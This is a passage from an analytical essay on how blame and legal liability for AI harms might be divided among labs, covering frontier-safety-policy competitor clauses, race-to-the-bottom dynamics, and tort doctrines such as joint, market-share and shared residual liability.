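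The sexist explanation led people to blame the developer and the company more, but not the system. An ordinary explanation did not change how much they blamed any of the three. People also thought the developer and the company had more of a duty than the system to make sure the decision was right, rating that duty on average at 4.10 for the developer, 4.03 for the company and 2.66 for the system.

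In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as low priority. She waited eight hours. In one version a doctor then saw her and prescribed medication, and in the other she died. Participants blamed the developer, the hospital and the system more when she died, and the effect was largest for the hospital.

Across the three studies, people blamed both developers and users heavily, which suggests that they don't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. In the hospital study, however, those who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their judgement of the system blamed the system less and the humans more. Lima and colleagues found that blame for the machine depended mainly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

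These stories had one developer, one user and no competitors, so they don't show how people would divide blame among rival labs. They do suggest that blame will depend heavily on the outcome. The hospital used the same system in the same way in both versions, and people's views about its duties hardly changed, but they blamed it more when the patient died. The public may therefore treat two labs that take the same risk very differently if only one of them causes harm.

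## How company safety policies use rivals as a baseline

Several frontier labs have written a form of the replacement argument into their safety rules. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a lab will look for in its models and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters, control who is exempt from the filters, and protect the models from theft. These policies are voluntary, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

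A competitor clause applies when a rival's model crosses the same threshold with weaker safeguards. The lab assesses the rival's model and may relax its own safeguards if it concludes that doing so would hardly change the total risk. It is then measuring marginal risk against a world that already contains the rival's model.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, counted thirteen organisations with safety policies in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon fit this description only loosely. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which may or may not include rivals'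 models. Neither passage mentions lowering safeguards because of a rival.

### What the clauses allow

The other four companies' clauses differ in what sets them off and in what they permit. The table gives the wording that GovAI compared.

| Company and version | What has to be true of other models | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
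| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards for that capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic scenario could occur without Meta's model | Treat its model as below the critical threshold |

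OpenAI set itself the strictest conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared. Anthropic's 2025 clause was looser. The company promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation, but not to stay safer than the rival.

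Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the narrower provision about security.

Meta's definition uses the "but for" test of causation as a company rule and has the same weakness as the test. A model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

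OpenAI's clause may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its policy because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company has the strongest commercial reason to use a competitor clause when its safeguards add this much overhead and a rival does without them.

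### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023 and has since changed its treatment of rivals twice. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

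The 2023 version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it replaced this exception with the much broader clause in the table, which required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

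Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's assessment of the rewrite, that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

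The company still promises to maintain its existing protections whatever others do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, to a list of "industry-wide recommendations" that it does not commit to following alone. It also dropped language that implied a pause.

The latest version is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company makes three commitments about competitors:

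- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if it has to.
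- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when several labs are equally advanced and one of them is careless, because a single careless rival releases it from the commitment to match the others. A race would also be most dangerous in that situation. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. For the commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they could.

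If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must justify this publicly by comparing its safeguards with its rivals', setting out the benefits of continuing, and reporting what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. This requirement doesn't limit how much risk they may accept.

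The appendix may soon apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, so the pause is not evidence that the appendix constrained the company. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

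### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Anthropic mainly argues that a lab that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, while the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's existing protections took great effort to build, that the highest level of security is not currently possible, and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

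Williams and Freund also report the argument that, under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to overlook danger and keep finding that its models fell just short of a threshold, because declaring one passed meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. The November filing offers some evidence for this, because in it Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had observed the ability in a current model. A sceptic could answer that the declaration was easier to make because it no longer obliged the company to stop.

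Critics say Anthropic let people think its commitment to pause was binding. Williams and Freund largely accept this. The clause that made the commitment conditional was in a footnote, and the company did not correct people who missed it. Others say the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

It seems fairer to accuse Anthropic of misleading people about how firm its promise to pause was than to accuse it of breaking the promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and it had always called the policy a living document. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when it has strong reasons not to pause. If the company may withdraw the promise as soon as such reasons look likely, it hasn't given anyone much assurance. Some people may also have relied on the promise, such as researchers who joined Anthropic because of it.

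Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

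They still had several worries. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and reporting that the risks are unacceptable will alarm people less than a pause would. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Anthropic could also easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

They argue that if Anthropic can't act alone, its own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation. Its record on this is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked draft of an Anthropic bill not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would slow development across the industry. Mowshowitz also remarks that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, which is a fair objection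 to any standard based on comparison with rivals.

### Checking a rival's safeguards

A lab that wants to use a competitor clause honestly has to find out what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. A lab may not know this even about its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a lab may have to rely on published test results, which can be exaggerated and are often produced using different methods.

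Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and two companies may achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that labs seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and that competitive pressure may lead them to overrate their own and underrate those of other labs.

A lab's mistakes about how careful its rivals are do not cancel out, because it may lower its safeguards if it wrongly thinks a rival is careless but just keeps the ones it has if it wrongly thinks a rival is careful. One rival that seems careless may be enough for the lab to lower them. If a lab examines four rivals, all of them careful, and has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one, the chance that it wrongly finds at least one careless is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

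The problem can be partly solved. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and outside auditors with access to several labs could compare their safeguards directly. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would mean much more if the confirmation had to come from such an auditor.

### When the comparison is accurate but harm still rises

Even an accurate comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the total risk would stay the same:

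- The people who want to do harm know about the careless rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They would gain nothing from using both models together.

They think the first two are questionable and the third unlikely. A criminal may already use a famous chatbot and never have heard of a more dangerous model that takes some skill to install. One model may also be better at planning an attack while another is better at writing the code for it.

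For accidents, the number of users matters as much as the rate of harm. Suppose that a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to 20 in every million of them each year, or 200 people. A large lab has 500 million users and a rate of 2 per million, which makes 1,000 people. If the large lab relaxes its safeguards to the small company's standard, it will harm 10,000 people a year, and the total will rise from 1,200 to 10,200. The large lab could truthfully say that its product was no more dangerous than one already on the market. (These figures are invented.)

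Competitor clauses would be easier to defend if they covered only the risks for which models are close substitutes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to take this approach by letting companies compare their security with that of openly available models. This makes sense because guarding a model against theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one. It is less clear whether companies may make the same comparison for their other safeguards.

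### How small steps add up

Suppose that five labs each regard a 2% increase over the prevailing risk as too small to matter. The prevailing risk is that of the riskiest model on the market, and we can set it at 100 to begin with. One lab releases a model with a risk of 102. The next lab takes 102 as its baseline and releases a model at 104.04. By the time all five have had a turn, the risk is 110.4. After four rounds the labs have made 5 × 4 = 20 releases, and the risk is:

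100 × 1.02²⁰ = 148.6

The risk has gone up by 49%, although no release was more than 2% riskier than the one before it. If each lab releases a model every three months, this increase takes a year.

Every lab can defend its own record, because its four steps would have raised the risk by only 8.2% if the others had taken none, and the other four labs would still have raised it by 37% if it had refused to take part. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator monitors the total risk.

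The risk rises because the baseline moves. If all five labs measured their releases against the original 100, none could go above 102, however many rounds there were, so no single model could become much riskier than the first. Total risk could still grow as more people used the models.

OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than its rival would also stop the highest risk level from climbing if every lab followed it, because no lab could then become riskier than the laxest one. But the others could still move close to that lab's level. If one lab's risk is 100 and four labs are at 50, those four could move to 99 and still claim to be more careful than the worst. One careless company could lead four others to nearly double their risk in a single round of decisions. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard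 for everyone. Better safeguards also don't guarantee lower risk, since a lab with slightly stronger safeguards may have a much more capable model.

### How much a lone safeguard achieves

The labs can reply that expensive safeguards are wasteful if they don't make anyone safer. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Suppose 100 criminal groups want help with an attack, and 90 of them would respond to a refusal by switching to a careless rival's model that would help any of them. A careful lab's filters would then stop at most ten groups. The lab might prevent more attacks by spending the same money on tools that help hospitals and banks defend themselves.

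This is a good reply when nearly everyone would switch and the lab spends the savings on something safer. None of the clauses GovAI quotes requires the lab to spend the savings that way. Ten attacks may also be well worth preventing, depending on what the groups are planning.

The reply also leaves out the effect on later regulation. If only one of five labs drops its safeguards, a regulator can remove the danger by dealing with that company, but if the other four do the same, it has to deal with all five. The careful labs' safeguards are therefore more useful than they seem when a rival drops its own, because they keep the problem small enough to fix.

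A lab may not suffer badly from being stricter than its rivals, since a reputation for safety can win it customers and recruits. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose in November after it announced its pause. One day's share price is a poor guide to how a long pause would affect a company, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that any restraint by a single company is ruinous.

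### Rivals' standards in other industries

Other dangerous industries normally compare a new risk with existing ones, but they don't normally use a competitor's lower standard as a reason to lower their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. One airline's crashes don't make another airline's passengers safer. Even with hijacking, where an attacker can choose the airport with the weakest checks, the authorities try to improve that airport rather than let the others relax their checks.

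European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This standard is also relative, but it compares the new system with good current practice instead of the laxest competitor. The five labs could not have taken even the first of their twenty steps under such a rule.

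Nuclear regulators accept small increases in risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats the added risk from a change to a plant as very small if it raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage by less than one in a million. But the commission uses the plant's own risk as the baseline and expects operators to track the combined effect of their changes, so that small increases at a single plant don't add up unnoticed. AI would need the same tracking across companies.

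Research on dangerous pathogens offers the closest parallel to a competitor clause. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new danger. But officials strictly supervise biosecurity research, so a laboratory does not decide alone how much risk its work adds. An AI lab that uses a competitor clause judges the added risk of its own product, and its revenue may depend on the answer.

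## How liability can be divided among many contributors

After an AI disaster, courts would decide who pays for the damage. They have long had rules for injuries with several causes, but they developed most of those rules for cases with a few defendants and one injured person.

### Hunters, drug makers and labs

Under joint and several liability, someone who suffers an indivisible injury can collect all the damages from any one of the people legally responsible for it. Whoever pays can then ask the others for their shares. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager severely injured in a novice motorcycle race sued the organisers, who wanted his parents to bear part of the cost. California's highest court kept the rule that one defendant can owe the victim all the damages, but let those responsible divide the cost among themselves according to fault. California's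 voters narrowed the rule in 1986, so that each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for losses such as pain.

Joint liability suits an AI disaster with a few known contributors. Suppose criminals use three labs' models to shut down a group of hospitals, causing $1 billion in losses. A court finds a start-up 60% at fault, a large lab 30% and a fairly careful lab 10%, and the start-up is bankrupt. The hospitals can demand the full $1 billion from the careful lab. If the two solvent labs then split the start-up's $600 million in proportion to their own fault, the careful lab pays $250 million in total, two and a half times its share. If each lab owed only its own share, the hospitals would be $600 million short. Joint liability moves that loss from the hospitals to the labs that still have money, however careful those labs were.

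The hospitals would still have to show that each lab contributed. The California Supreme Court's *Summers v. Tice* (1948) is the leading case on what happens when a victim can't do that. Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. He was uphill of them, in plain view, when a quail flew up and both men fired in his direction. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose shot had injured his eye. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury, and Summers could show only a 50% chance for each man.

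The court unanimously decided that each hunter had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for all of it. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains that the burden shifts only if the victim can show that no third person could have caused the injury.

In a similar AI case, a thief might rob a bank's customers with help from one of two chatbots, made by two labs that were careless about safeguards and kept no logs. Holding both liable would give labs a good reason to keep logs, since a lab that could show its model was not involved would owe nothing. But the rule fails if the thief might have used a third model that anyone can download, or if one of the two labs had taken proper care. It would also be much harsher with ten careless labs than with two, because each of the ten would owe the full amount despite having only a 10% chance of having caused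 the harm.

The California Supreme Court faced a much larger group of suspects in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell developed a tumour years later and could not find out who had made her mother's pills. She sued five companies, but the court noted that about 195 others had also sold the drug. The rule the court had used for the two hunters did not fit, because the company that made the pills might not be among the five.

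The judges created market-share liability by four votes to three. If the companies in court together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills the plaintiff's claim concerns. The reasoning works best over many cases. Suppose a company sold 20% of the pills, and a thousand women have identical claims. With perfect evidence, it would pay in full for about 200 of them. Under the new rule, it pays a fifth of each of the thousand claims, which adds up to the same amount.

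In his dissent in the California Supreme Court, Justice Richardson objected that the plaintiffs could win large sums without proving that any defendant had probably caused their injuries. The drug makers were no better able to disprove causation than the women were to prove it, so shifting the burden practically decided the case. This objection is serious if the payments are meant to compensate Sindell for a wrong done by the companies that paid, but weaker if the rule is meant to make each company pay for the harm from its own sales.

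In 1985 the California Supreme Court held that a company with 10% of national DES sales did not have a "substantial" share of the market. An AI lab with a tenth of its market might therefore escape liability if a victim sued it alone.

For AI, market-share liability seems most useful for large numbers of similar harms from an unidentifiable model, such as machine-written fraud. Its weakness is that the pills came from one formula, whereas models differ a great deal in how readily they help a criminal. With invented figures for three labs:

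| Lab | Share of conversations | Frauds assisted per million conversations | Share of all assisted frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 1 | 16% |
| Middle | 30% | 2 | 19% |
| Smallest | 20% | 10 | 65% |

A court that divided the damages by market share would charge the largest lab three times what it should pay and the smallest less than a third of what it should. The court could instead divide them by each lab's share of the risk, but it would need reliable tests of every model, including versions the labs have withdrawn.

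### A 0.38% share of climate change

Climate lawsuits are the closest thing to a test of how courts treat one company's small part in a worldwide harm. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide who lives below a lake fed by melting glaciers in Huaraz, Peru, sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the ice and put his house at risk of a flood. According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, lowering the lake would cost about €3.5 million. Lliuya asked RWE to pay a percentage of that cost equal to its share of all industrial emissions, which researchers first estimated at 0.47% and later at 0.38%. At the later figure, RWE would have owed about €13,300.

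A lower court dismissed Lliuya v. RWE because no single company could answer for global climate change. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and heard evidence. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* sets out its reasoning. RWE argued that its contribution was negligible. The judges replied that a contribution should be compared with other contributions, not with the total, and RWE ranks 42nd in one study of the world's largest emitters. They thought that a company of its size could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s. Its government permits did not protect it, because the relevant part of German property law concerns the damage, not whether the conduct was lawful.

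Lliuya nevertheless lost in May 2025. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected any such flood to be only about 20 centimetres deep there. His side wanted to multiply the probability by two to four to allow for further warming. The judges said it would still be below 5%, too low for a claim.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case changed. Columbia Law School calls the liability findings groundbreaking, but Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) points out that the remarks about small shares were not needed for the decision and so are not binding. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) stresses that the court never investigated whether the company's emissions had contributed to the danger. The judges therefore accepted the theory of liability for a small share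 but have not yet had to apply it to evidence.

If other courts adopt the comparison with fellow contributors, a frontier lab will find it almost impossible to argue that its share is too small. It would also be easier to sue ten labs than the 263 companies of RWE's size that Lliuya would need to recover the whole €3.5 million. (CMS puts the court and expert costs of his case at around €800,000, or sixty times the sum in dispute.)

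In other respects an AI case would be harder. A company's percentage of emissions is a sensible measure of its part in climate change because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but AI has no comparable unit. The court's treatment of the 1% risk is even more discouraging for anyone hoping to use the courts to prevent a catastrophe. It may be reasonable to dismiss a claim over a 1% chance of shallow water around a house, but a court that considered only the probability would also dismiss a claim from someone who could prove a 1% chance of a pandemic.

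### The replacement argument in court

Courts call the replacement argument market substitution, and mining and oil companies have used it for years. Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in Australia to produce coking coal, which steelmakers need. Its expert said that if Australia refused, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead. The expert argued that emissions would then be as high or possibly higher, because Australian mines follow some of the strictest rules in the world. This combines the no-difference and worse-actor versions of the replacement argument.

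The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales (2019) rejected both arguments. The company had no evidence that a foreign mine would open. India had taxed coal, and poorer countries might follow Australia's lead instead of taking its place. Any replacement would also depend on prices. The court cited *WildEarth Guardians*, a 2017 American case about a federal agency that had assumed other suppliers would replace every ton of coal from its land. The American judges called this assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

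The Australian judge also objected in principle that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project might have the same impact. This objection is less convincing than those about evidence. Whether a mine's emissions are acceptable may depend partly on what would happen without it, and a company that could prove another mine would replace its own could fairly complain that the judge had simply assumed the impact was unacceptable. The judge's finding that mining would not move abroad is also awkward, because it relied on experts who agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal. If so, those mines might have replaced at least some of Rocky Hill's output.

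The decision has limited authority. Pursuit's *Climate change in court* notes that the ruling does not bind the courts of other Australian states or the Federal Court. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case* lists earlier cases in which Australian courts accepted versions of what critics call the "drug dealer's defence".

In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The Hague Court of Appeal cancelled the order in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024). The judges agreed that companies like Shell have a duty of their own to limit emissions, even where no statute says so. But they could not find a percentage that science required of Shell in particular, and they doubted that the order would achieve anything.

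Their doubt came from how Shell might comply. Only a third of the customer emissions Shell reported came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest came from fuel it bought and resold. Shell could meet the target by reselling less, but another trader would then supply the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's expert pointed to the bankruptcy of Enron, a large energy trader, which had disturbed the oil market for only a few months. Milieudefensie's experts cited research on American drilling licences, which found that each barrel left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. The Hague Court of Appeal replied that this research concerned production in a whole country, and that competitors can make up for a cut in resale more easily than a cut in production.

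The two courts differ more over who has to prove what than over economics. Gloucester Resources needed permission, so it had to show that other producers would replace its output. Milieudefensie wanted an order against Shell, so it had to show that other producers would not replace Shell's. When nobody knows how rivals will respond, the side with the burden of proof loses. A law that required labs to get a licence before training a model would therefore put that burden on the labs, while a law that left victims to sue would put it on the victims.

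The distinction between producing and reselling also applies to AI. A cloud company that offers somebody else's model is easy to replace, since customers can get the model elsewhere. A lab that trains a new and more capable model is a producer. If the drilling figures held for AI, the lab's restraint would prevent between a fifth and three-fifths of the harm, but nobody has measured the equivalent effect.

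The Dutch Supreme Court heard the Shell case in May, and its judgment is expected in mid-2027 (Chambers, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, 2026). Shell's chief executive has said that a court ruling would not reduce customers' demand for petrol, diesel and gas (Insurance Journal, 2026). In contrast to the earlier Dutch ruling on customers' emissions, a Paris court ruled in June that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026).

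### AI liability law in Europe and America

The European Union abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its main instrument is now the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defect kills or injures someone, destroys their data or damages their private property, the manufacturer must pay even if it took care. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a court may presume that the defect caused the damage when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a patient injured in the hospital attack might have a claim, but the hospitals and most victims of fraud would not.

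Victims in the United States mostly depend on state tort law, under which they usually have to show that a company was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges held the owner liable because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Following common practice is therefore not a complete defence. A lab that relaxed its safeguards to match a rival's would be in the tug owner's position if keeping them would have been cheap compared with the harm.

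Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company's model was the cause. The state's 2025 law on frontier models requires labs to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it relies on fines and doesn't give victims a new right to compensation.

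### Making rivals pay the excess

All these rules assume that the defendants have enough money to pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) starts from the premise that they probably won't. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and estimates of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States reach $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier labs should cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is. American insurance companies already have a similar arrangement, in which surviving insurers help pay the customers of one that has failed.

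Suppose a lab causes $200 billion of damage and goes bankrupt after paying $50 billion. Four other labs have to find the remaining $150 billion, and a regulator has given them risk scores that add up to 100:

| Lab | Risk score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $60 billion |
| C | 30 | $45 billion |
| D | 20 | $30 billion |
| E | 10 | $15 billion |

The main purpose of dividing liability this way is to change what labs do before a disaster. If the first lab has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster each year, its conduct costs lab B an average of $600 million a year. An outside audit that halved that chance would save B $300 million a year and the other three a combined $450 million. B would therefore have a financial reason to press for the audit and even to pay for it, although it would prefer the others to pay. Friedman also expects labs to share more safety technology, since a method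 that makes one lab safer would reduce every lab's expected liability.

Making rivals pay for the harm a lab causes could encourage labs to take more risks, so Friedman would make the lab at fault spend all it has before anyone else pays. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a lab facing bankruptcy already has no financial reason to care whether it leaves $10 billion or $150 billion unpaid. The proposal would shift that unpaid loss from victims to rival labs, which are much better placed to object in advance. Friedman recognises that bankrupting a lab could be a mistake, for instance if hostile buyers acquired its technology. Alternatives include setting a fixed sum at which rivals start to pay, or treating their payments as loans.

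The scheme could still be very unfair to a careful lab. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mainly measure how big a lab is. If B doubled its spending on safeguards, its score would still be 40. If the formula took safeguards into account and B's score fell to 20, B would owe $37.5 billion instead of $60 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to be careful. But the regulator would then have to measure how safe each lab is, and the other three labs would have reason to dispute the result because they would have to cover the $22.5 billion difference.

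Some of the apparent unfairness of shared liability is deserved, because a lab can add to the risk of an accident without causing one itself. Under ordinary liability, a lab whose early launch made its rivals cut their testing would owe nothing as long as its own model did no harm. Under shared liability, it would owe part of the damages when one of those rivals had an accident. But this method is crude, because a lab that had spent years urging its rivals to slow down would pay by the same formula.

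In this example, a start-up with a score of 1 would owe about $1.5 billion for an accident in which it had no part, enough to bankrupt most start-ups. Exempting small companies would protect competition, but larger companies could then owe huge sums for a careless start-up's accident, while the start-up would pay nothing toward theirs. The scheme also needs a list of members, and a foreign lab that publishes its models for anyone to download might be among the riskiest developers and the hardest to make pay.

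Rivals who have a reason to police one another will also have a reason to meet, and established labs might agree on safety standards that also keep newcomers out. Friedman would write an explicit antitrust exemption into the statute, which would make genuine safety agreements easier but such abuses harder to challenge. Limiting the exemption to agreements that a regulator has approved would reduce this danger. Inspectors from a rival company might also learn commercial secrets, so independent auditors paid jointly by the labs seem a better choice to do the monitoring.

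### What nuclear power shows

American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors must pay a retrospective premium, which is charged only after an accident. In 2023 this premium was capped at about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. The cap rises with inflation, and operators can pay in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the premiums together come to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage.

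Unlike Friedman's scheme, the act charges every reactor the same maximum, however well its operator runs it. The fixed limit makes the cost predictable, so a new company could plan for it more easily. But as Kierans and colleagues point out, the harm can exceed the cap on liability. A fund of $16 billion would have covered a thousandth of Friedman's figure for the pandemic.

There is some evidence that shared liability leads competitors to watch each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. Its confidential ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. But the companies also feared that one more accident would turn the public against all of them, so the retrospective premium does not fully explain the inspections.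 Cooperation was also easier for them than it would be for AI labs, because most served separate regions and did not compete for customers.

The nuclear system depends on insurers being willing to provide the first layer of coverage. For AI, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, find that insurers explicitly cover some losses and are excluding others, while older policies leave it unclear whether some are covered. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the records they need to set prices. Better data would help insurers price frequent, moderate losses, but no database can contain enough catastrophes to price one. Insurance also can't replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for a harm has little reason to insure against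 it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

### Punishing the smaller accident

Some AI catastrophes would be too large for the responsible lab to pay for afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have led to an uninsurable one. The lab would then pay for the risk it took while the lab still exists and there is still someone to sue it.

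Suppose a lab releases a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million. To make the lab face the full $1 billion in advance, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. The lab would then pay $10.05 billion, or 201 times the damage it did.

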